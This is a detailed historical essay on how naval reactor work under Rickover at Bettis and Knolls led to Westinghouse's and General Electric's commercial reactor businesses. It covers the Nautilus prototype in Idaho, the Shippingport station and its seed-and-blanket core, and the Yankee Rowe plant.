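# How naval reactor work fed the commercial nuclear businesses of Westinghouse and General Electric

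## The companies, the laboratories and the reactor types

Westinghouse and General Electric (GE), both American electrical manufacturers, together supplied most of the power reactors in the United States. Each learned reactor engineering in the late 1940s and early 1950s at a government-owned laboratory that worked on propulsion plants for Navy submarines. Westinghouse went on to sell reactors closely related to the one in the first nuclear submarine. GE sold a different type, which had a less direct connection to its naval work.

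### The government's monopoly

The Army had run the wartime atomic program, the Manhattan Project, so secretly that it forbade the project's sites to share technical data with one another. On 1 January 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the program. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists among its purposes government control of "the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", meaning the uranium-235 and plutonium used in reactors and bombs. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the AEC was the sole owner of such material, and officials took the law to cover also the reactor core, the vessel around it, the controls, and the cooling circuit up to the point where heat passes to ordinary steam machinery.

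The Act also tightened secrecy. According to the encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" became one on "Control of Information" while it was in Congress, and the law did not mention any non-governmental use of nuclear energy. *Nuclear Navy* (1974), an AEC-sponsored history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how the Act ended some naval officers' hopes for a nuclear project of their own.

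A manufacturer could still build turbines and pumps on its own, but it could not own a power reactor or its fuel. Its engineers needed a security clearance to read the technical reports, and getting one in practice meant working on a government project. According to Touran (2020), in *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, a new Act in 1954 allowed private ownership and operation of reactors.

Westinghouse and General Electric entered the nuclear field before anyone knew whether nuclear electricity could compete on price with conventional power. In 1946 the government laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, invited industry to lend engineers for what was meant to be the world's first power reactor. Westinghouse sent John Simpson and Philip Ross, among others, and General Electric sent Harry Stevens. The reactor was never built, but the engineers learned from the work and got to know Hyman Rickover,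 a Navy captain who was also there to learn.

Rickover had run the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships during the war and had bought equipment from both companies. He left Oak Ridge convinced that the Navy could have a nuclear submarine within a few years, and he spent much of the next two years pressing the idea on a reluctant AEC. Naval Reactors, the office he eventually led, was a section of the Bureau of Ships from August 1948 and also a branch of the AEC from early 1949. Rickover could therefore draft a request from one agency and then draft the other's approval, though collecting the signatures might still take weeks. He stayed in charge until 1982. Industry feared him because he personally controlled huge sums in contracts, according to an admiring submariner's foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990).

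### Government laboratories with company staff

The AEC owned nearly everything in the field but had almost no one to run it. In the summer of 1947, according to Hewlett and Duncan, only one person on its Washington staff had any reactor experience, and he was a research physicist. The AEC therefore kept a wartime arrangement in which companies staffed and managed laboratories that the government owned and funded. One example was Bettis, the Westinghouse laboratory near Pittsburgh.

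The site was a 160-acre former airport. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory* notes that Westinghouse bought the land. The terms allowed the government to buy it later, and the government owned the laboratory itself. The staff were Westinghouse employees. Their manager, Charles Weaver, was thirty-four and had a background more in sales than in engineering. The company's president let him recruit from every department, over the objections of managers who did not want to lose good people.

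The AEC reimbursed Westinghouse's costs and added a fee, which the two sides fixed in advance from an estimate of the year's spending. The rate was 5 percent on the first $5 million and less above that. For fiscal year 1950 the estimate was $2,431,430 and the fee was $121,570, which stayed the same whatever the work cost. The fee was too small to explain why a corporation of that size wanted the job. Gwilym Price, the president of Westinghouse, feared that GE already had a lead in atomic energy, and he wanted his company to be ready if a civilian market appeared. GE made a similar calculation with less enthusiasm. William Milton, who took over GE's own atomic laboratory in 1950, reminded Rickover that GE had to make a profit and that the submarine reactor brought in none.

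The contract is less clear about who made the decisions. Nobody could say in 1949 what designing a submarine reactor would involve, so instead of defining each side's obligations, the lawyers wrote of "a spirit of partnership and friendly cooperation". An AEC office in Pittsburgh handled purchasing and administration. Naval Reactors made the technical decisions, and made them early. The AEC had given the basic design of the reactor to Argonne, its laboratory near Chicago, and the detailed engineering to Westinghouse. Argonne's naval group wanted until September 1949 to compare water, gas and liquid metal as coolants. Rickover did not want to wait, so he asked Argonne which it would choose if it had to choose at once. In March Argonne answered that water was the most promising, as he had known it would. That settled the matter for both Argonne and Westinghouse. The decision was a gamble, because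 the experts he was overruling thought it premature and no other company was free to start on an alternative.

### One mission at Bettis, several at Knolls

GE had got into the field earlier. In 1946 the head of the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves, asked the company to run the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. GE agreed, and in return the government promised it a nuclear laboratory at Schenectady, New York, where the company had its research laboratory. This became the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory. Hewlett and Duncan read the word "Power" in the name as a sign that GE really wanted the laboratory for civilian electricity.

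Knolls therefore had several jobs from the start. As late as November 1949, the AEC ranked the Navy project third among GE's duties, behind the Hanford plant and a reactor that would generate power while breeding new fuel, and ahead of general research. The breeder was the project the Knolls scientists cared about. By early 1950 it was clear that the reactor would not breed well, and the AEC declined to build it. Knolls turned in earnest to a submarine reactor cooled by liquid sodium only after this decision. Even then, GE proposed to keep about half of the laboratory's technical staff on work for Hanford. Rickover had authority only over the submarine project at Knolls, and a different branch of the AEC directed the laboratory as a whole.

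Price set up a separate atomic power division at Westinghouse in October 1948, with the submarine reactor as its only responsibility. Unlike General Electric, the company had neither Hanford nor a breeder project. It signed its first contract with the AEC that December, before it had a laboratory. Westinghouse had built no reactors by then, while Argonne had designed at least six that worked. Westinghouse's laboratory, Bettis, had one very demanding customer, and the arrangement reduced the company's control over the division. Hewlett and Duncan judge that the division had in many respects closer ties to Rickover's office in Washington than to its own headquarters a few miles away, which was awkward for a firm that hoped to turn the work into a business.

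### How the two reactor types make power

Both reactor types that the companies later sold are light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the split releases heat and two or three new neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones, so the core needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons by collision. In these reactors, the cooling water is also the moderator. Because water absorbs some of the neutrons, natural uranium, which is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, cannot sustain the reaction. The fuel must be enriched uranium, which contains a larger share of uranium-235. Rods of neutron-absorbing material slide into the core to slow the reaction and out to speed it up.

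In a pressurized-water reactor (PWR) the heat then reaches the turbine in four steps:

1. Pumps force water into a heavy steel vessel and through hundreds of channels between the fuel elements.
2. The water grows very hot but stays liquid, because the whole circuit is under high pressure.
3. This water, by now radioactive, runs through tubes in a steam generator. Its heat crosses the tube walls and boils a second, separate supply of water on the other side.
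4. The steam from the second supply drives the turbine, condenses and goes back to the steam generator, while the first supply returns to the core.

The radioactivity stays in the first circuit. Only that circuit needs shielding, and people can work next to the turbine.

A boiling-water reactor (BWR) has no second circuit. Pressure in the vessel is lower, so the water boils among the fuel elements. The steam rises through equipment that removes droplets and goes straight to the turbine, then condenses and returns to the vessel. This design needs no steam generators, which are large and expensive, but the steam carries some radioactivity, so the turbine needs shielding while it runs. In the late 1940s, engineers also believed that bubbles in the core would make a reactor hard to control, which was one reason the Navy's designers wanted their water under pressure.

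The other reasons have to do with submarines. Shielding is the heaviest part of a naval reactor plant, and because it surrounds the reactor, a smaller reactor also needs less of it. A small core requires highly enriched uranium, which the weapons program also wanted, so the design had to use as little of it as possible. Water suited these constraints because neutrons travel only about a fifth as far in it as in graphite, the usual moderator of the time. Touran gives this as one of two reasons why physicists at Oak Ridge proposed water for a submarine, the other being that the Navy already understood pumps, valves and boilers. Gas carried heat poorly and would have needed a bulky plant. Sodium carried heat very well, but it reacts violently with water and became so radioactive in use that nobody could have entered the reactor compartment for many hours after a shutdown.

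The main purpose of a naval reactor was to let a submarine run for a long time between refuelings. The best American submarine of 1948 could keep up its speed fully submerged for about an hour before its batteries ran out. The *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, traveled more than 62,000 miles on its first load of fuel. Cost mattered little compared with that advantage, and the U.S. Naval Institute history puts the cost of the national effort behind the ship at about $200 million.

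An electric utility has different needs from the Navy. Its plant is on land, where it can surround a large reactor with as much concrete as it likes, and it can shut down for refueling at a convenient season. It cares about the price of a kilowatt-hour compared with coal, and highly enriched uranium is a poor value by that measure. Pressurized water is also at a disadvantage because it produces steam at a lower temperature and pressure than a modern turbine can use, so more of the heat is wasted. For the submarine plant, the turbine makers returned to design conditions some twenty years old and improved on them with newer materials. The Navy could accept the inefficiency, but a utility would pay for it over the life of the plant. A reactor's success in a submarine was therefore at best weak evidence that the same type could be economical on land.

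### The prototype in Idaho

Before the *Nautilus* put to sea, Westinghouse built a complete copy of its power plant at the AEC's reactor testing station in the desert west of Idaho Falls. Rickover's group packed the plant into a section of submarine hull, exactly as it would sit in the ship. A more cautious design would have spread the machinery out so that engineers could reach and replace whatever failed. The tight space would make mistakes harder to correct, but the builders would learn early what did not fit. They also surrounded the hull with a tank of water to reproduce the way the sea would scatter neutrons back toward the crew. Touran says that during one inspection Rickover made the team move a coffee maker out of the hull because the real submarine would not have one there. President Truman laid the ship's keel in June 1952, while the prototype was still under construction.

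The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 31 March 1953, with Westinghouse engineers and the submarine's future crew at the controls, and it first produced substantial power on 31 May. (Touran has it at full power by that date. The U.S. Naval Institute history goes only as far as "produced power", which is the safer reading.)

Westinghouse now employed people who had designed, built and run a power reactor big enough to drive a ship. GE's sodium-cooled prototype, in New York State, had yet to run. Neither company had a commercial reactor to sell, and the law at the time barred utilities from owning one. The first large pressurized-water plant to generate electricity for the public, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, would also be a government project.

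## How a cancelled aircraft-carrier reactor became the Shippingport power plant

The Shippingport reactor began as a power source for an aircraft carrier. In August 1950 Admiral Forrest Sherman, the Navy's senior officer, asked whether a nuclear carrier was feasible, and a year later the AEC wanted Westinghouse to study the question. Lawrence Hafstad, who directed the AEC's division of reactor development, kept the study away from Rickover because he feared that Rickover would just enlarge the submarine reactor. In January 1952 Westinghouse delivered a 133-page comparison of six designs. Its engineers thought five would work but didn't recommend any of them. Rickover's group chose a design that used ordinary water within a few days, and Hafstad then assigned Rickover and Westinghouse to build a prototype on land. Rickover expected it to take four years and cost as much as $150 million.

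By then Robert LeBaron, who chaired the committee that linked the armed services to the AEC, wanted the reactor to supply electricity and make plutonium for weapons as well. Rickover objected that these aims conflicted. Fuel that stayed in the reactor as long as a ship required would yield plutonium of little use in bombs, and a power station does not need machinery rugged enough to go to sea. In September 1952 the AEC nevertheless moved electricity production from last to first among Rickover's criteria for choosing a site, so the carrier reactor was already partly a power project before it was cancelled.

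### The cancellation and Murray's proposal

President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 determined to cut spending. The AEC reduced its civilian power program to a single project, a sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor. On 31 March Lewis Strauss, the president's adviser on atomic energy, told the National Security Council that dropping the carrier reactor and the Air Force's nuclear bomber would save more than $200 million a year. The bomber project continued, but on 22 April Roger Kyes, a deputy secretary of defense, recommended postponing the carrier reactor indefinitely, which in practice cancelled it. The administration had also cancelled the sodium-graphite reactor, and Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, protested that the government's work on civilian power had nearly ended. Eisenhower replied that he would consider a proposal to turn the carrier reactor into a civilian one.

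Thomas Murray, an engineer, was Rickover's strongest supporter among the commissioners who ran the AEC. After the March meeting he had suggested to Dean that the AEC merge the carrier project with its civilian work. He now drafted the proposal and took it to Eisenhower on 4 May. Two days later the National Security Council approved $7.9 million for research on a power reactor derived from the carrier design, but no money to build it.

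LeBaron and Kyes thought private industry would pay for large power reactors. Walker Cisler, the president of the utility Detroit Edison, said that a group of companies he led was ready to develop one. Murray answered that none of the twenty-seven companies interested in atomic energy could do so at its own expense, and Rickover had seen nothing at Westinghouse or General Electric to suggest otherwise. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, took Murray's side. Its Republican chairman, Sterling Cole, wrote that refusing to start a plant was "not an act of economy but of folly". Some Democrats on the committee wanted a government reactor because they feared that a few companies would otherwise monopolize a new source of energy.

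### The case for comparing designs first

Hafstad saw two ways to run the project. The first was a plan Rickover had prepared at Murray's request, which was to remove from the carrier design whatever only a ship needed and build the result. Hafstad accepted that this would produce a working reactor soonest, but he expected Rickover to change as little as possible, and he doubted that a slightly modified ship's reactor would be a good example of what nuclear power could do.

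He preferred a plan from Stuart McLain, who headed the AEC's production reactor branch. Under McLain, Argonne was spending close to $2 million a year on reactors that used ordinary or heavy water, and other laboratories and contractors had studied cores of slightly enriched uranium. McLain wanted to spend a few months comparing the possibilities before the AEC committed itself. The comparison might favor a much larger reactor, and McLain thought only a large one might produce electricity at close to the cost of a conventional plant. He also wanted more organizations involved. By early 1952 Rickover had moved almost all naval development from Argonne to Westinghouse, and McLain expected him to give the other laboratories and companies just as little work on the power reactor.

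According to Duncan, Hafstad's division also objected that the pressurized-water design used too much scarce uranium-235 for the government to encourage it in civilian plants. The division argued that building such a reactor for international prestige could distort the whole development of the technology, and that once Rickover had entered the civilian program, it would be impossible to get him out.

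The AEC shared the doubts about economics. *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace* (Davis, 2014) recounts that in early 1954 the AEC picked five reactor types for development and ranked them twice, by readiness and by long-run economics. Only the pressurized-water and sodium-graphite types would be ready for a large trial within two or three years. The economic ranking almost exactly reversed the order, with pressurized water last and the boiling-water reactor third. The Joint Committee wrote that the pressurized-water design had "a poor long-term prospect for producing low-cost atomic power". I would not put much weight on the economic ranking as a forecast, because the two types at the top, a liquid-fuel reactor and a fast breeder, were the furthest from construction and their costs were therefore the least known.

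Murray and Rickover answered mainly that it was valuable to build something soon. The AEC later explained, in a 1958 volume on the plant quoted by Davis, that engineers could plan stations of 200 or 300 megawatts with more confidence after running one of intermediate size. Rickover also replied that nobody could yet make a pressure vessel for the larger reactor that Hafstad's staff wanted. The finished plant supports his claim to some extent, since Duncan writes that its vessel was the largest that industry could fabricate and that this limited the station to 60 megawatts. Rickover could also point to the submarine prototype in Idaho, which reached full power in June 1953 and made a simulated run across the Atlantic. His answer to the complaint about shutting others out was weaker. He would let companies send engineers to work on the project, as they had at Oak Ridge in 1946, but would not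 share responsibility beyond Westinghouse and the utility that would operate the plant.

### The votes of June and July 1953

The commissioners met on 16 June without staff and kept no record of the discussion. They decided that the new reactor would follow the carrier design, that it would use slightly enriched uranium, and that Naval Reactors would build it under Hafstad's general supervision. Rickover's group had written the technical directive that the commissioners approved. Within a week Rickover had also drafted instructions for Hafstad to sign that put the decision into effect.

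On 1 July Strauss replaced Dean as chairman, which gave the losing side another chance. Strauss was a retired reserve admiral who did not want to appear to favor the Navy. He and Henry Smyth, a physicist on the commission, doubted that the specifications were independent of the carrier's requirements, and Rickover had to expand and explain them to satisfy the two men.

The commissioners took up the question again on 9 July. Robert Peterson, who headed Hafstad's industrial power branch, pleaded once more for a reactor big enough to be economic. During the discussion, Rickover noticed Hafstad and Peterson watching the door. A courier then arrived with a letter from Cole. Cole wrote that Congress would probably provide $7 million to start construction, but that his committee was worried about "too heavy emphasis on the Navy aspects" and wanted to see the AEC's organization plan before it took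 effect. Murray suspected that power companies were behind the letter. Strauss thought it wise to wait. Murray replied that the real question was whether the AEC or the Joint Committee ran the atomic energy program. The commissioners reaffirmed their decision.

The opposition lasted through August. Members of the AEC's General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, complained that nobody had consulted them. Scientists from the national laboratories objected to putting almost all the money for power reactors into a design that offered no impressive advance. On 20 August even the Secretary of the Navy told Strauss that the Navy did not want to take part in a project without a military purpose. He offered to transfer Rickover if his presence caused difficulty, but the AEC declined.

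The 1958 volume says officials of the AEC and the Joint Committee reached a "consensus" in favor of the plant. They may have agreed on wanting to build something, but the volume leaves out what Duncan calls a battle that split the staff, the commissioners and the committee. The outcome committed the government, at least for the moment, almost entirely to light-water reactors, which is why it comes up in later arguments about lock-in, where a technology stays dominant because it was adopted early.

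### The bargain with Duquesne Light

Westinghouse got the reactor work without competing for it. A supplement to its Bettis contract, signed on 9 October 1953, made the company responsible for designing, making, assembling and testing the reactor and its primary cooling circuit, which the AEC would own. The Joint Committee mildly criticized the choice, presumably because other companies had hoped for a share. The AEC then adopted a more formal process, starting with the choice of a utility, in which boards invited proposals and evaluated them in writing.

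Murray announced the project to utility executives in Chicago on 22 October. The AEC hoped to have the plant running "in three to four years", according to Time's *Atomic Age New Phase*. Murray did not explain in his speech how a company could take part, and by the end of November only two had made offers. At his urging, the AEC issued a formal invitation, and it had nine offers by the deadline of 15 February 1954.

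The best offer came from the Duquesne Light Company of Pittsburgh, one of Westinghouse's oldest customers. Duquesne would provide a site it owned on the Ohio River at Shippingport, twenty-five miles northwest of the city. It would build the turbine plant at its own expense, operate the whole station, and put $5 million towards the reactor. It would also buy the reactor's steam at a high price, equivalent to 8 mills (0.8 cents) per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The AEC's staff valued the offer at more than $30 million over five years, against $24 million for the next best, and the AEC could cancel at any time without penalty. The AEC chose Duquesne in March 1954, and the two signed the contract on 3 November.

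Philip Fleger, the lawyer who chaired Duquesne's board, had been interested in nuclear power for some time and had taken a university course on it with his best engineers and executives. He worried that the government would build power reactors alone if industry did not offer good terms. The deal also suited a fairly small company, because it capped what Duquesne could lose and brought it worldwide publicity. Fleger gambled that the AEC would charge no more than the cost of conventional power after the first contract ran out.

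He was roughly right about the price. *Operating Cost and Environmental Radiation Monitoring at the Shippingport Atomic Power Station*, a mid-1970s review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, says the 8-mill rate applied to the first 1,467.5 million kilowatt-hours, which works out at about $11.7 million. The plant passed that output in fiscal year 1964, and the rate then fell to between 2.30 and 3.07 mills, depending on the cost of fuel at Duquesne's other stations. Even so, the company did not profit much from the arrangement. In 1973 Shippingport's electricity cost Duquesne about 7 mills per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of 5.8 across all its plants.

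### What Bettis scaled up

Rickover organized the work much as he had for the submarines. Each of his engineers in Washington had a counterpart at Bettis, and he approved the key appointments there. John Simpson, one of the Westinghouse engineers who had been at Oak Ridge in 1946, became project director in September 1954, when Rickover made the laboratory reorganize around Shippingport and its three naval reactor projects.

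Before the detailed design began, Naval Reactors wrote rules for what the plant had to do. Some sound obvious, such as keeping the coolant in a sealed system. More demanding rules required the reactor to shut down even with one control rod stuck in its highest position, and to remove, without outside power, the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown. Once Rickover had agreed to a rule, nobody at Bettis or in his own office could change it without his approval.

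Many of the large components, including the main coolant pumps, hydraulic valves and steam generators, were enlarged versions of those in the submarine plant. The steam pressure, 600 pounds per square inch, came from the carrier studies. Enlarging the equipment was difficult. The pressure vessel stood almost 35 feet high and weighed 264 tons, which was at the limit of what a manufacturer could make. Still, using proven types of component moved much of the burden from the designers at Bettis to the manufacturers. Westinghouse built the pumps itself and ordered the vessel from Combustion Engineering and the steam generators from Foster Wheeler and Babcock & Wilcox.

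The builders were less familiar with what surrounded the reactor. On land they could use concrete for shielding, and they had to fit the reactor to an ordinary power station's turbine and generator and protect the people living nearby. Bettis enclosed the reactor and its primary circuit in a set of large, connected, airtight steel vessels, mostly underground, to hold any radioactive vapor that escaped from a broken pipe. Duncan calls Shippingport the first station with such a containment.

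### The seed-and-blanket core

The core was the most original part of the plant. A core large enough for a carrier or a power station would have tied up a large stock of weapons material if it had used highly enriched fuel, as submarines did. Naval Reactors and Bettis had therefore looked at slightly enriched uranium for the carrier, and the AEC required it for the civilian plant, though nobody had built a power reactor of this kind.

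The straightforward approach was to give every fuel element the same slight enrichment. In 1953 Alvin Radkowsky, the chief physicist at Naval Reactors, proposed a seed-and-blanket core, which concentrated the enrichment in one place. It worked as follows:

1. A small "seed" of highly enriched uranium sustains the chain reaction.
2. Some of its neutrons pass into a much larger "blanket" of natural uranium around it.
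3. There, uranium-238, which makes up more than 99 percent of natural uranium, absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium.
4. The plutonium splits in its turn, so the blanket produces power and partly replenishes its own fuel.

Radkowsky's arrangement was expected to draw half or more of the plant's power from natural uranium. When the seed ran down, the operators could replace it and leave the blanket in place. Bettis could also start designing the blanket before anyone had settled how much enriched uranium the core needed, which helped the schedule. Bettis physicists improved the idea by arranging the seed as a ring instead of a central cylinder, which spread the power more evenly. By the summer of 1954 the design had priority. It performed well at Shippingport, although the industry later preferred simpler cores with uniform, slightly enriched fuel.

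### The choice of uranium dioxide

The seed could use fuel much like that of the *Nautilus*. The blanket was a harder problem because its elements had to outlast at least two seeds in hot water under intense radiation. Uranium metal corrodes in hot water and changes shape under radiation. If an element failed, the water could carry radioactive material around the primary circuit, and the plant might have to shut down.

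Bettis first looked for a corrosion-resistant alloy and, after an exhaustive study, favored mixtures of uranium with molybdenum and niobium, or with silicon. In the summer of 1954, samples from a test reactor suggested that the uranium-molybdenum alloys would corrode badly in service. Molybdenum also absorbed too many neutrons. Meanwhile, a smaller group at the laboratory was getting encouraging results with uranium dioxide, a ceramic. Rickover preferred the alloys and suspected that the ceramic looked promising because Bettis had not studied it long enough to find its faults.

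Rickover had to decide soon because manufacture of alloy elements had to begin in July 1955, though oxide elements could wait until the end of the year. On 26 April he went to Bettis, listened to both sides and telephoned a metallurgist in Britain to check one point. By Duncan's account, the call if anything strengthened the case for alloys. But Rickover reversed himself, persuaded that hot water should do little to uranium dioxide because corrosion is oxidation and the compound is already oxidized. He ordered blanket elements of uranium dioxide in tubes of zircaloy, an alloy of zirconium.

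The choice of uranium oxide fuel for Shippingport's blanket was perhaps the most influential technical decision in the project. By the mid-1970s, GAO noted, practically all water-cooled reactors used uranium oxide. Bettis was the submarine laboratory, but it had developed this fuel, one of Shippingport's main contributions to the industry, for the civilian plant. It is hard to say how much of the choice was judgment and how much was luck, since the evidence was incomplete and the man deciding had favored the other option.

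### Schedule and cost

Eisenhower started the first bulldozer at Shippingport by remote control from Denver on 6 September 1954. In March 1955, when the design was 15 percent complete, the contractors agreed on a schedule that called for the last component to be in place twenty-four months later. Strauss wanted the United States to have the world's first full-scale nuclear power station, and he knew that the British were building one at Calder Hall. The British station came first and was supplying the national grid by October 1956, although it also made plutonium for weapons.

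Rickover visited the site at least once every two weeks. He would fly to Pittsburgh in the afternoon, question his staff in the car, climb through whatever part of the plant was in trouble and take the midnight train back to Washington. His personal pressure worked on manufacturers but not on building crews, whom he did not understand. When a supplier of structural steel was holding up the job, he telephoned the president of its parent company and the problem was solved that day. At the site, his own managers dreaded that a sharp remark to a worker would start a walkout. Steel shortages, strikes and a late reactor vessel delayed the work. Eight weeks before testing was due to start, workers had finished fewer than a quarter of the pipe welds.

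The estimate for building the nuclear portion rose with the delays. The AEC had authorized $37.7 million. In the summer of 1956 Westinghouse asked for $45.0 million, and in January 1957 it expected to need about $55 million. The reactor core, though novel, accounted for little of the increase. The estimate for installing the equipment rose from $3.2 million in 1954 to $12.8 million in 1957, mostly because Dravo, the construction firm Westinghouse had hired, could not keep up with the pace, and partly because the first figure had been much too low. A review committee found that Westinghouse had not taken full responsibility for controlling its subcontractors' spending. It recommended that the AEC not run large construction projects through a research and development organization again, and Rickover agreed.

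Rickover was also frank in public about the overrun. On 7 March 1957, he told the Joint Committee that all reactors would cost considerably more and take considerably longer than people had expected (testimony reprinted in Kearney 2015, *Admiral Rickover on Advanced non-LWR licensing*).

The yearly figures from GAO allow a check on the early estimates. Through June 1958 the government spent $48.2 million on construction and equipment. Adding Duquesne's $25.3 million gives $73.5 million for the whole station. In 1953 Hafstad had guessed $75 million for construction, and Rickover had revised this to no more than $55 million. Hafstad's guess was much the better one. He was badly wrong about development, for which he had allowed $25 million. The government had spent $62.9 million on research, design and technical support by the same date, more than its share of the building. (GAO also gives $59.5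 million as the government's cost of building the nuclear portion, but that total runs over several decades and probably includes later modifications.)

### A government representative in the control room

The last dispute was about who could shut the reactor down. Under the contract, Duquesne took over the station once the reactor supplied enough steam to bring the turbine up to speed and synchronize the generator with the power network so that the two could be connected. In September 1957 Lawton Geiger, who managed the AEC's Pittsburgh office, wrote to Fleger that this was too early because nobody would yet have tested the reactor thoroughly at different power levels. Fleger took this as an insult. The AEC had spent three years training his operators, and Duquesne had received no suggestions when it recently asked how to improve their training.

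On 10 October a reactor at Windscale in England released radioactivity into the air, and investigators partly blamed the staff's errors of judgment. Rickover cited the accident to support his position. He proposed that Duquesne take over as the contract provided, with government representatives at the key positions to observe and advise. These could be Westinghouse employees from Bettis. If the two sides disagreed about safety, the operators would shut the plant down. Fleger wanted Duquesne to decide who was present. On 9 December, a week after the reactor's first chain reaction, the two men agreed that Duquesne's staff would hold all the operating positions and would shut the plant down if either side raised a safety question.

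A week later the operators began to bring up the turbine, but Naval Reactors stopped them because some procedures were incomplete. Twenty-two people from the three organizations spent most of the night correcting the faults. Rickover flew in the next day and decided the agreement was too weak. That night, with the turbine at the point of synchronization, he halted the work again. He would let it continue only if a government representative was present at all times with authority to shut down the reactor himself.

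Duquesne did not dispute that the AEC owned the reactor but, according to Duncan, feared that Rickover's representative would use the power without regard for the needs of the company's network. The appointment of Lieutenant Commander Donald Iselin as the first representative settled the matter. He was a Navy engineer who had worked on the site, and all three organizations trusted him. The generator joined the network on 18 December, and the station reached its full 60 megawatts at 11:10 on the morning of 23 December 1957.

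Fleger and Rickover soon extended the arrangement to the whole contract, which lasted a quarter of a century. Rickover wanted someone on watch who understood the reactor but did not answer to the company running it. The representatives rarely used their authority. Rickover had obtained that authority for them by refusing to start a plant that the government owned. He would not have the same leverage over a reactor that a utility had bought for itself.

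### Good performance at a high price

The plant ran well. Bettis had designed the first seed to last the equivalent of 3,000 hours at full power. It lasted 5,806, until October 1959, and the second lasted 7,900 hours against a design life of 5,000. Calculations showed that the blanket supplied more than half the power, as Radkowsky had hoped. Faults included three failed coolant pumps in four years and steam generators that needed modification, but none cast doubt on the basic design.

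Shippingport also suited a utility's needs because it could follow changes in demand or supply a steady load. According to the American Nuclear Society (ANS), it could go from zero output to 20 megawatts in one minute, whereas a modern coal unit on Duquesne's system took 110 minutes to reach 35 megawatts. ANS's *Atoms on the Grid!* also describes two 1,000-hour runs at full power in 1958.

Rickover put the cost of Shippingport's electricity at about 64 mills per kilowatt-hour, roughly ten times the 6 mills of an average steam plant. When the reactor started, Time magazine reported a cost of as much as 65 mills, compared with 4 mills for coal plants in the Ohio Valley. Duquesne paid 8 mills for the steam, and the government bore most of the remaining cost.

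The comparison is somewhat unfair to pressurized-water reactors. Shippingport was small and the first of its kind, and Time attributed much of the expense to testing several versions of the same equipment to find the best. The AEC had never expected competitive power from it. But the figure supports McLain's warning that a plant of this size could not show whether nuclear electricity would pay. Shippingport had shown that a pressurized-water reactor could work reliably for a utility, as Murray and Rickover had promised.

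Rickover's standards also raised doubts about the economics. John McCone, an industrialist who succeeded Strauss as the AEC's chairman, toured Shippingport, Bettis and Knolls in September 1958. Duncan writes that McCone thought the work magnificent, but so elaborate and expensive that a civilian industry was most unlikely to copy the methods. Rickover and his contractors told him that industry would have to reach the same standards. People outside the program had told him otherwise, though they had less data to support their view. McCone worried that many companies were investing heavily in reactors without understanding what they were getting into.

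## What Westinghouse took from naval work into its commercial business

When McCone toured Shippingport in September 1958, Westinghouse was already building another civilian reactor, for private owners. A group of New England utilities had formed the Yankee Atomic Electric Company in 1954, soon after the Atomic Energy Act allowed companies to own reactors. (What is Nuclear's *The Yankee Rowe Story* (2024) puts the number of utilities at ten, while Yankee Atomic's own history, *Yankee Rowe*, puts it at eleven.) According to What is Nuclear, the partners wanted to move fast, so they chose the pressurized-water type that had succeeded in submarines and the AEC was building at Shippingport. They hired Westinghouse and Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm that was also the architect-engineer at Shippingport.

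Nobody had yet run a civilian plant of this type, so the best evidence that it would work came from the Navy. That evidence helped Westinghouse win its first large utility customer. To deliver the plant, Westinghouse then needed an organization of its own.

### A reactor business outside Bettis

Bettis was a government laboratory doing government work, so Westinghouse built up its commercial business elsewhere. In September 1953, two months after the final vote on Shippingport, it set up an atomic equipment department that Hewlett and Duncan describe as completely independent of Bettis. The department made the non-nuclear parts of reactor plants on a commercial basis, first in temporary quarters at McKeesport, near the laboratory, and from late 1954 in a new plant at Cheswick, Pennsylvania. By 1957 Westinghouse also had an atomic fuel department, with factories at Cheswick and Blairsville.

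Westinghouse had to pay for the fuel factories itself because Rickover did not let manufacturers of naval cores use government buildings or money. He also made them bid against one another for fixed-price contracts, even though Bettis had not finished working out how to make the cores.

But the government also kept such factories busy with its orders. Between 1951 and 1966, Westinghouse's fuel department made 20 of the 171 cores for reactors designed at Bettis, including three of the five for Shippingport. The government's contracts with outside manufacturers for these cores totaled $296 million in fiscal years 1955 to 1966. Hewlett and Duncan write that Rickover and his staff also wanted the orders to create an industry that could supply the civilian reactors of the 1960s. Westinghouse, like its competitors, could therefore learn to make fuel by filling naval orders before utilities were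 buying much of it.

The naval side was still much the larger. Around 1958, by Time's count, Westinghouse was working on 24 submarine reactors as well as Yankee.

### Who paid for Yankee

The New England utilities owned the plant jointly through Yankee Atomic, which would sell them the plant's electricity. Bonds covered 35 percent of the financing and bank notes another 30 percent, according to What is Nuclear. The utilities presumably provided most of the rest as shareholders.

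The AEC helped through a program it had announced in January 1955 for utilities willing to build nuclear plants. The American Nuclear Society's *A Yankee Success Story in Pictures* puts the AEC's contribution at $5 million for research and development, plus five years without fuel charges. The Greenfield Recorder's *Yankee* (2016) gives the figure as $8.8 million plus five years of fuel. The larger figure may include the value of the waived charges, but that is a guess.

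Construction of the Yankee plant began in 1958, and it went into service in late 1960. During construction, Time gave the cost as $57 million. The Greenfield Recorder puts the final figure at less than $40 million, little more than half the cost of Shippingport. Westinghouse later rated Yankee at 185 megawatts, about three times Shippingport's output.

Yankee benefited from much more public money than the AEC's $5 million. The government had already spent about $110 million developing the type of reactor the utilities were buying, and they paid for almost none of that work. Research and development for the submarine prototype in Idaho had cost $47 million over four years, and developing Shippingport had cost another $62.9 million. Some of the work, such as the design of the seed, was of no use to Yankee.

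### Water, pumps, vessels and calculations

Some of the most useful naval research was basic. When Rickover's staff began reviewing what was known about hot water in contact with metal, they were surprised at how little engineers knew. A small change in the water's temperature, flow or chemistry could leave deposits that carried radioactivity around the plant or made moving parts stick. Naval Reactors paid for laboratory studies of corrosion and wear, and any later builder of a pressurized-water reactor needed the results.

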